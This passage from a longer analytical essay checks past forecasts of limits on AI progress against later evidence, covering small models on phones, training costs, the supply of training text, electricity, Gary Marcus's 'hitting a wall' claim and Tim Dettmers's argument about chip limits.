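Developers also learned to train small models on the output of large ones, a method called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its large model R1 to train a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had built. The result scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, while Alibaba's chat version of the same size scored 47%. The training did not increase the memory needed for the parameters. Part of the gain came from the model writing out long chains of reasoning before answering, as R1 does, which takes time and fills the cache.

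The fourth method is to use only some of the parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network selects which other parts process each token. All the parameters still have to fit in memory, but the phone reads only the selected ones. LFM2.5-8B-A1B has about 8 billion parameters and uses about one billion at a time, so at 4 bits it needs around 4 GB of memory but reads only about 0.5 GB per token. In Artificial Analysis's tests on the iPhone 17 Pro, it took 5.7 seconds to process a 1,024-token prompt and generate a 256-token reply. Two models that use all of their 9 billion parameters for every token took more than 25 seconds and scored only three or four points higher on average.

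The research group Epoch AI collected GPQA Diamond scores that show the combined effect. I have added the memory that the parameters alone would need at 4 bits each.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1.8 trillion (an estimate) | 900 GB | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7.2 billion | 3.6 GB | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8.0 billion | 4.0 GB | 30% |
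| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 4.1 GB | 61% |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4.2 billion | 2.1 GB | 61% |

Guessing scores about 25% on this test, so Llama 3's near-tie with GPT-4 means little, but the later scores are well above that. It took just under two years for a model small enough for a phone to score twice as high as GPT-4, with less than 0.5% of GPT-4's estimated parameters.

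By November 2026, running language models on phones was no longer unusual. ケータイ Watch's *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？* (2026) reports that Google's small model Gemini Nano comes built into expensive phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp. In the same month, Almog (2026), in *Run an LLM and Whisper on the Phone, With No Server Bill*, described tools that let app developers add a language model and speech transcription that work offline. Almog's company makes the tools, so his view that most AI features in phone apps don't need a server is partly a sales pitch.

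### How long a capability takes to come home

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on one good gaming graphics card to match the best models in the world. It first calculated the largest model that would fit in the card's memory, allowing 0.54 bytes per parameter (4 bits plus scaling factors), a cache for 8,000 tokens and about 2 gigabytes of overhead. Nvidia's RTX 4090 could hold about 27 billion parameters. Its successor, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could hold about 40 billion.

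The group then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best open-weight models small enough to fit on a graphics card, and another to the scores of the best models of any size. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
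| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, ratings from people comparing two answers | 12.4 months |

These figures use data up to August 2025, and the individual scores are consistent with them. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. The following July, EXAONE 4.0 32B, an LG model that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74%.

The lag in everyday use is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, and the longest lag comes from the only measure that uses human judges. The allowance of 8,000 tokens is also small for models that reason at length. If a model writes 20,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 15 GiB, which leaves room on the RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters. But Epoch AI considered only models that fit entirely on the card, and people who accept slower answers can run bigger ones.

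A phone has far less memory than a gaming card, so models that fit on a phone take longer to match the best models. Tunguz puts the lag at 23 months for GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of May 2024, based on its score on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. GPQA Diamond gives a similar figure. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67% on it in August 2026, a level the best models passed between September and December 2024. Two tests are limited evidence, and both use short questions with checkable answers, which suit small models.

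### What still does not fit

The most capable model of the day has never fitted on a phone. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, but the largest open-weight models show the scale. These have recently trailed the closed ones by only about four months, by Epoch AI's measure. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes one, Kimi K2 Thinking, as having a trillion parameters and using 32 billion at a time. At 4 bits it reads 16 GB per token, so an iPhone 18 Pro could in principle write seven tokens a second, but the whole model takes 500 GB, more than 80 times the memory the phone can spare. Even PrismML's compression would leave it at about 140 GB. Phone memory is not catching up quickly, as the iPhone 18 Pro has the same 12 GB as its predecessor.

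Artificial Analysis reports that phone-sized models score near zero on long, multi-step jobs of the kind that leading models do as agents. They also recall facts poorly. The best of those tested on the iPhone answered 15% of the questions correctly in a test of factual recall. This weakness may last longer than the others, because facts take up space in a model and better training can only reduce that space so far. However, a phone with a connection can look facts up.

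Headline scores also don't account for waiting time. Nanbeige4.2-3B tied for first place with an average of 63 when each answer could use up to 16,000 tokens of context. When Artificial Analysis allowed only as many tokens as the phone could generate in a minute, the model's score fell to 18 because it ran out of time before it finished reasoning. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which had scored 58 under the larger limit, came first under the one-minute limit with 47.

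On the three-part score, the limit was real, since GPT-3 at 16 bits needs 350 GB of memory, far more than any phone has. The limit kept each frontier model off the phones of its day, so the claim that a given model would not fit was correct. The claim that its capability would not fit was wrong, because performance like GPT-3's reached laptops in under three years, and phone-sized models overtook GPT-4 at science questions in about two. Google's engineers and OpenAI gave no date, so an error in years cannot be calculated.

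## Have money, training data or electricity run out, as forecast?

While small models began running on phones, training the largest ones took more computing power every year. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers estimated when developers would run out of money and good training text, and how large a training run the electricity supply could support. Some of the dates they forecast have now passed.

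### One training run for the price of the US economy

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked out how long anyone could afford this growth.

A petaFLOPS-day is the amount of computing that a machine running at a thousand trillion operations a second does in a day, about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At Google's cloud prices, it cost about $450. GPT-3 took around 3,600 petaFLOPS-days to train, which would have cost $1.65 million if the chips were never idle. A model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have taken just over a million and cost more than $450 million. If the doubling continued for a few more years, the cost would become absurdly high.

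| What one training run would cost as much as | Amount | Date on the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Everything the United States produces in a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

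These dates assume constant prices, but cheaper computing hardly changes them. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser found a similar limit in the supply of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. On the old trend, by the end of 2025 a single model would have needed all of them for three years. If the supply had been ten times their estimate, that date would have been one year later.

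They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute needed to stay on the trend line.

The trend did break. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the old trend, the largest run would have used about a thousand times as much by then. In the table, a single run in 2024 costs as much as a year of Apollo, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million that year on the final training runs of all the models it released.

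Like the forecast by Thompson and colleagues for computer vision, this one described a path that the forecasters did not expect anyone to follow. But Lohn and Musser gave a date by which developers would have to leave that path, so their forecast could be tested. They were right about both the limit and the date, but less accurate about what would come next. They expected progress to depend far more on better algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, and they advised the US government to attract researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on computing. Algorithms did improve, but developers also kept buying compute at a rate that was modest only compared with the earlier one. Training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3.

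Money has not run out. Epoch AI currently estimates that the cost of training a leading model is rising 3.5-fold a year. This higher spending accounts for part of the growth in training compute, and most of the rest comes from chips, whose performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, an earlier Epoch AI paper, estimated that costs were rising 2.4-fold a year, enough to push the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive known run by July 2026 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure may be too low, because companies disclose little about their newest models.

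The cost of the final training run is also an increasingly poor guide to what developers spend. In 2024 the final run accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, and the rest went on experiments, generating data and other research. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The Apollo programme took 2.2%, according to the figure Lohn and Musser used. But Apollo was a single programme, while this investment pays for many companies' buildings and chips, most of which also serve customers.

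There are signs of financial strain. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that five of the biggest builders, including Microsoft and Amazon, were about to invest more than their businesses brought in as cash. But two months later, after a case study of Anthropic, it judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

Lohn and Musser's reasoning also applies to the new trend. At 3.5-fold annual growth, the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million in mid-2026 to $450 billion by about the end of 2031. Either the growth in spending slows before then, or someone spends money on the scale of the Apollo programme to train one model.

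### The last of the good text

Developers cannot buy another few trillion words of good writing the way they can buy more chips. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the amount of text in training sets with the amount in existence. Most of the group worked at Epoch, now Epoch AI.

They first estimated the stock of high-quality text, meaning text that had passed a filter such as editing, peer review or approval by many readers. Scientific papers, of which there are up to 170 million at about 6,000 words each, contain up to about a trillion words. Digitised books hold between 0.6 and 1.8 trillion, and public computer code the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. Such sources supplied 30 to 50% of the text in existing training sets, and filtered web pages made up much of the rest. The researchers scaled up in proportion to get a total of 9 trillion words,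 with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion. They assumed that this stock grew by 4 to 5% a year, in line with the world economy.

The largest training set in October 2022 had 2 trillion words, and the maximum size was doubling every 16 months. With those round figures, the largest training set would use the whole stock of high-quality text in about three years, at the end of 2025. The group's full model gave an earlier median date, the middle of 2024, and projected that the stock would almost certainly run out before 2027 if trends continued. Lower-quality web text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

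Two years later, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, moved the median date for running out to 2028, with an 80% chance of it falling between 2026 and 2032. They estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly thirty times the earlier estimate.

Most of the increase came from two findings by other researchers in 2023. The first was that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than curated books and papers, which multiplied the stock by five. The second was that a model could train on the same text several times without learning much less from it, which multiplied the stock by another two to five. The 2022 forecast had assumed that good text meant curated text and that a model would train on it only once. Both were method assumptions, in the terms used for the older forecasts, and both proved wrong within a year.

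Thirty times as much text postponed the date when text would run out by only about four years, which implies that use was growing about 2.3-fold a year, faster than the 1.7-fold in the first forecast. The date also depends on how developers train, because small models trained for longer, like Meta's LLaMA, use more text for the same compute. Developers would exhaust the stock by 2027 if they trained on five times as much text as the most compute-efficient recipe requires, and by 2025 if they trained on a hundred times as much.

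Training sets have since exceeded the 2022 stock of about 11 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, including some text written by other models.

Developers also looked for text and training signals elsewhere. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* describes OpenAI and Google securing, and sometimes paying for, text from Reddit forums and news organisations. Others had models generate practice material, which by 2024 worked reliably only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Programs can check answers in those fields, which also made it possible to use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. The developer supplies the problems and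 a way to check the answers, but nobody has to write out the solutions. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason at length largely this way.

Text is finite, and training sets were growing much faster than the supply, so the 2022 forecast described a real limit. But it misplaced that limit and dated it at least two and a half years too early, or about four if the revised date proves right. The limit did not stop models from improving. Villalobos and colleagues had listed better filtering, generated data and more efficient learning as reasons they might be wrong, but a reader who took only the headline date from the paper would have been misled.

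Nobody can check the revised forecast yet, because its range runs to 2032. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training on private posts and messages would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and it would gravely violate users' privacy. Training ever larger models on the same text could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. The group expects developers to find a way past the shortage, mainly because they will spend far more on solving it once data is scarcer than chips.

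### Six gigawatts by 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that would be possible by the end of the decade. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

The group estimated the power such a run would need from that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, the chips needed 1,700 watts each, or 27 megawatts in all. A run in 2030 would be 5,000 times as large, but chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would halve the power needed, and the run would last three times as long. Together, these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 208 times as much power as Llama's, or just under 6 gigawatts (GW). At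 the time, all the data centres in the United States together drew about 20 GW on average.

Epoch AI then estimated how large a run each resource would allow.

| Limit in 2030 | Expected supply | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
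| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay | not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Delay limits training because some of the work has to happen in sequence. Each layer of a network needs the output of the layer before it, and each parameter update builds on the previous one, so beyond a certain point adding chips no longer shortens the training run.

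The forecast was therefore that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips, but that neither would probably limit training runs before they reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It covered only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would spend hundreds of billions of dollars to do it.

Data centre construction has so far kept pace. The largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 1.5 million. The largest sites are approaching 1 GW, and the highest power capacity at a single site has been doubling every ten months. If that continued, a site would reach 6 GW in early 2029.

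Colossus 2 could do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 40% of its top speed, ten times as many as were used to train Grok 4. A shortage of power at single sites therefore doesn't explain why the largest known training run has not grown since July 2025. Some companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it. Companies also need the chips for experiments and for customers, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that customer demand was growing much faster than supply.

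The supply of chips may become a problem sooner than the 2024 estimate suggests. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it isn't statistically significant. If the compute used in a training run keeps growing fivefold a year, each run will need twice the share of new chips that a run needed the year before, unless runs also get longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer at some point, which could slow that growth after 2027.

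Getting electricity to data centres is already difficult. Builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but new transmission lines and grid connections can take longer (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but has trouble delivering it. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that data centres' demand for power is growing 19% a year while the grid is growing 2%, and that large technology companies are turning to their own gas plants. The 19% is well within the 10 to 30% that Epoch AI had thought achievable.

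*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) found in September that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment threatened even the best-known projects. After the midterm elections in November, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risks, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026). That is more than twice the 90 GW that Epoch AI had projected for all US data centres in 2030, so developers could abandon most of those plans and the forecast could still come true.

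The forecast is for 2030, four years away, so it can only be given an interim score. Power constraints are delaying projects but have not yet stopped the growth in data centres. The largest known training run would have to grow 400-fold by 2030 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A later review, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, again found that the trends could feasibly continue to the end of the decade. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons they might not.

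### "Hitting a wall"

Other sceptics thought that developers would get the resources but gain less and less from them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). He argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He added that these laws are observed regularities that could stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. Because models even larger than GPT-3 were already showing weaker gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, he wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

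Marcus recommended combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. As evidence, he cited a 2021 NetHack contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural network by about three to one. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, so players cannot memorise it.

The idea that scaling had stalled became widespread in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. He said that it now mattered more to scale the right thing, and did not conclude that AI would stop improving.

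Later evidence supports him on both points. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements, in which case it is weaker evidence about scale. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, models that do not reason at length have gained 6 points a year. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

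Reports of a slowdown in pretraining were therefore largely correct for their time, though OpenAI's records, published in November 2026, show that its models' prediction errors fell much faster that year than before. People who inferred from the slowdown that capability would stall were wrong. Developers moved compute into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason for longer before answering, and overall progress sped up.

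Marcus has since described his article more narrowly. He told Communications of the ACM that it "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. That is fair to part of the article, where he argued that scale alone would never produce real understanding. But he also suggested that the limits might already have arrived in early 2022. GPT-4 appeared a year later, trained with about sixty times as much compute as GPT-3, and was far more capable.

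The article's claim about diminishing returns was about two years early, and the slowdown it predicted affected one method but did not block progress in general. Its claim about AGI has no date and remains open. That claim will be hard to settle because developers no longer rely on scaling up pretraining alone. Today's models write and run ordinary programs as they work, which brings them closer than GPT-3 was to the hybrid Marcus recommended.

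## Are chips so near their physical limits that AI progress must stop?

The forecasts about money, text and electricity assumed that chips would keep improving. Tim Dettmers, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also works at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks they have almost stopped improving. He made the case in a December 2025 blog post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He developed some of the most widely used quantisation methods, so he knows the hardware well, and he does not dismiss AI. A month later he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text.

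### From wires to a deadline

Dettmers starts his argument with the movement of data. A chip has to bring numbers to the circuits that do arithmetic on them. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient, but they help less with moving the data, and Dettmers says the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a store of data on the chip itself. Processors have several levels of cache built with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because the data sits further from the circuits that need it. Dettmers writes that engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that no memory could keep it supplied with data.

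Dettmers then claims that GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, and that later generations were better only because manufacturers added features that can each be added only once. These include special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. A 16-bit number can be halved only four times before it reaches one bit, and Dettmers thinks that going below 4 bits already loses as much as it gains. That leaves improvements to the rack, a cabinet of chips wired together to work as one machine, and he expected those to run out in 2026 or 2027.

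Dettmers gets the deadline by combining this with a rule he sees in many fields, that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources. While chips improved exponentially, laboratories could make steady progress at roughly steady cost. Once chips stop improving, the cost of steady progress has to grow exponentially. He therefore gave AI "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling", which means until December 2026 or December 2027.

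He does not expect research to make up the difference. He considers the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, close to the physical optimum, and he thinks even a superintelligent machine would run into the same diminishing returns.

The "AGI" in his title includes physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy, and he expects little from robots. By that definition, a system that could do every desk job would still not be AGI. His deadline for scaling does not depend on that definition, so it can be tested separately.

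### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads the group at the cloud company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, answered Dettmers within a week. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu pointed out that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do. During inference the figure is often below 10%. Better software and training with 4-bit numbers could each recover some of the rest.

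In training, going from 20% to a perfect 100% would be a fivefold gain, but the compute used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. Perfect software would therefore replace only about one year of that growth, and a more realistic doubling would replace about five months.

The low figure for inference also partly supports Dettmers, since it comes mostly from the same memory bottleneck that slows language models on phones. Software can help by serving many people at once, so that each parameter the chip reads is used for all of them. Fu and Dettmers disagree about how much more such engineering can help, and Dettmers considers efficient inference largely solved.

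Fu's other point, that current models reflect older hardware, is a stronger objection to a deadline of one or two years. According to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a server with eight of Nvidia's older chips has 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of memory that the chips can share at high speed, while a newer rack of 72 chips has 14 or 20. A model with two trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up two terabytes, so it is too large for the server but fits easily in the rack. Nesov expected OpenAI to keep a smaller model as its flagship until it had enough of these racks, in mid to late 2026. If so, the models available to Dettmers in December 2025 were little evidence of what the newest hardware would make possible, even if chips never improved again.

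The two men later debated the question on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* They came closest to agreement on AI's impact, which both said comes from usefulness and wide adoption.

### What the chips show

The claim about 2018 can be checked against Nvidia's published specifications. The comparison below uses 16-bit arithmetic for both chips, and both have the special multiplying circuits, so none of the gain comes from using fewer bits or from adding those circuits.

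| | V100 (2017) | B200 (2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 18-fold |
| Power | 300 watts | 1,000 watts | 3.3-fold |
| Operations per joule | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10¹² | 5.4-fold |
| Bytes read from memory per second | 0.9 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹² | 9-fold |
| Operations needed per byte to keep the chip busy | 139 | 281 | 2-fold |

Dettmers's claim that GPUs maxed out in 2018 is wrong as he stated it. The B200 cost a few times as much as the V100, but it would have had to cost 18 times as much for performance per dollar to stay flat. Epoch AI also estimates that performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, though some of that improvement may come from lower precision, which Dettmers would count as a one-time gain.

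But the last row of the table supports his first premise. Arithmetic became 18 times as fast and memory only nine times as fast, so a program now has to do twice as much arithmetic on each byte to keep the chip busy. Energy efficiency improved by about 27% a year, far slower than the growth in training compute, so most of that growth has to come from buying more chips, as Dettmers says.

### How far away physics is

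Dettmers calls these limits physical, but they are limits of chips with electrical wires, the memory now on sale and the network designs now in use. Physics itself sets a much lower floor. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. The reason is that a bit has two possible states before erasure and one afterwards. This lowers the entropy of the memory by k × ln 2, and the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

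A B200 uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, or 150 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Chips could not necessarily become 150 million times as efficient, because one multiplication involves many logic gates, and ordinary gates discard information at every step. If an operation erases a thousand bits, it uses only 150,000 times the minimum for those bits. The minimum also assumes very slow erasure, and circuits that work quickly and reliably need more energy. Moving data takes much of the chip's energy too, and Landauer's formula gives no minimum for that.

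Landauer's bound can also overstate the minimum energy that computing requires, because it covers only the erasure of information. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle calculate without erasing its intermediate results, though nobody has built a useful large computer that way. The bound therefore can't be used to predict when chip progress will end, but it shows that the slowdown Dettmers describes comes from engineering and cost.

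### What a brain is worth

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on very little power. Dettmers, however, argues that human brains are as large as they can be, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support herself and a child with a bigger brain, and that digital computers are close to a similar limit. Digestion does not limit a computer's power supply, and a data centre drawing one gigawatt already receives as much power as 50 million brains.

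Comparisons of the energy efficiency of chips and brains depend on how much computing a brain does. In a 2015 essay, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, Dettmers estimated at least 10²¹ operations a second. He treated each neuron as a processor comparable to a small neural network, and concluded that machines were unlikely to surpass people in this century. Moravec had earlier used the retina to estimate 10¹⁴ operations a second, ten million times lower.

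Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, takes a position close to Moravec's. In *Thoughts on Hardware / Compute Requirements for AGI* (2023), he argued that a machine needs to run the brain's useful algorithms but does not need to copy the biochemistry neurons use to run them. He thought it 75% likely that, once researchers had found and refined such algorithms, a single gaming computer from early 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. Nobody has found them, so his estimate is as untested as Dettmers's. But his distinction between algorithms and biochemistry is sound; a pocket calculator, for example, multiplies without simulating the neurons of a person doing multiplication.

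The same distinction applies to *The Energy Challenges of Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), by Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan. They argue that present computers are far less energy-efficient than brains, and that a superintelligence would have to outdo a whole population of cooperating people, because human knowledge advances through such cooperation. Multiplying these two factors, they conclude that a superintelligence would need orders of magnitude more energy than a highly industrialised country has. They limit this conclusion to current kinds of computer and allow that hardware modelled on the brain might not need so much.

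The rough calculation below shows how much the result depends on the first factor. The figures are for B200 chips running at full speed and exclude cooling.

| Assumed computing power of one brain | Power to match one brain | Power to match a million brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations a second (Moravec) | 44 watts | 44 megawatts |
| 10²¹ operations a second (Dettmers) | 440 megawatts | 440 terawatts |

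The whole world uses about 20 terawatts of power, so the project is infeasible by the higher estimate, though by the lower one it could run in an ordinary data centre. Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion follows only if a machine has to imitate the brain in great detail, and no program described so far, from Deep Blue to current language models, became good at its task that way. Their argument shows that simulating a society neuron by neuron would take too much power, but not that superintelligence in general would.

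### One year later

Dettmers made his forecast at a good moment for a pessimist. OpenAI's own records show that its pretraining had hardly improved for almost three years. The records give each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If p is the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then

loss = −ln p, so p = e^(−loss)

and a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, explained that OpenAI was publishing the figures, despite their value to competitors, to help developers agree on shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for one of the newest models, all measured on OpenAI's internal code. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability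 of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Almost all of the second improvement came in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, and that the gains began with GPT-5.3. METR, which measures what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

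The speed-up may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on a web forum, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from the accumulated research and unused hardware all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. This explanation fits the timing well and resembles Fu's point about models lagging behind hardware. If it is right, the steep line is a one-time correction, but Dettmers would still have mistaken one company's backlog for a physical limit.

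The measurements are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could hide some of the earlier progress. That change can hardly explain the later fall, though, because it came long before 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows loss falling over time at Anthropic too.

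Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. Ivanov (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*) estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improve 52% as fast as the best open-weight models do overall (confidence interval 35 to 75%). If that holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is uncertain, a complete halt in pretraining would only slow progress by about half.

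Conversely, a sharp fall in loss may not show up in other scores. METR found that two broad capability indices stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss broke from its own, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. The indices still kept rising, however, and other measures show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. KIberblick reports that METR also measured the length of tasks, in expert working time, that agents can complete with a 50% success rate, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

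On the three-part score, the limit Dettmers described was partly real. Moving data is the bottleneck, and chips improve too slowly to supply most of the growth in training compute, but their performance per cost did not peak in 2018. The limit did not block progress in the first year. The earlier of his two dates has arrived, and OpenAI's pretraining improved faster in 2026 than in the three years before. Better methods may have contributed as much to those gains as more compute did. Loss figures do not show how much compute a model used, and the largest publicly known training run has not grown since July 2025. That would partly support his claim about scaling but undercut his claim that little remained for research to improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also contradicts that second claim, reporting that the training compute needed for a given capability falls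 several-fold every year.

Dettmers's later date, December 2027, can't be judged yet, and neither can his forecast that rack-level gains will run out by then. OpenAI's loss figures offer a way to check the date. Pachocki expects important new capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which capabilities. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in about five or six months at the 2026 rate, or in roughly three years at the old rate. If the loss is still well above 0.70 at the end of 2027 despite much larger training runs, Dettmers will have been about right on the date, though his claim that AGI will never happen has no deadline.

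## Which engineering limits held, and for how long?

Only part of Dettmers's forecast can be checked so far, but several older warnings about AI can be checked against decades of results. Some correctly described limits that a generation of researchers could not overcome, and a few of those limits still hold.

### Methods that worked on toy problems

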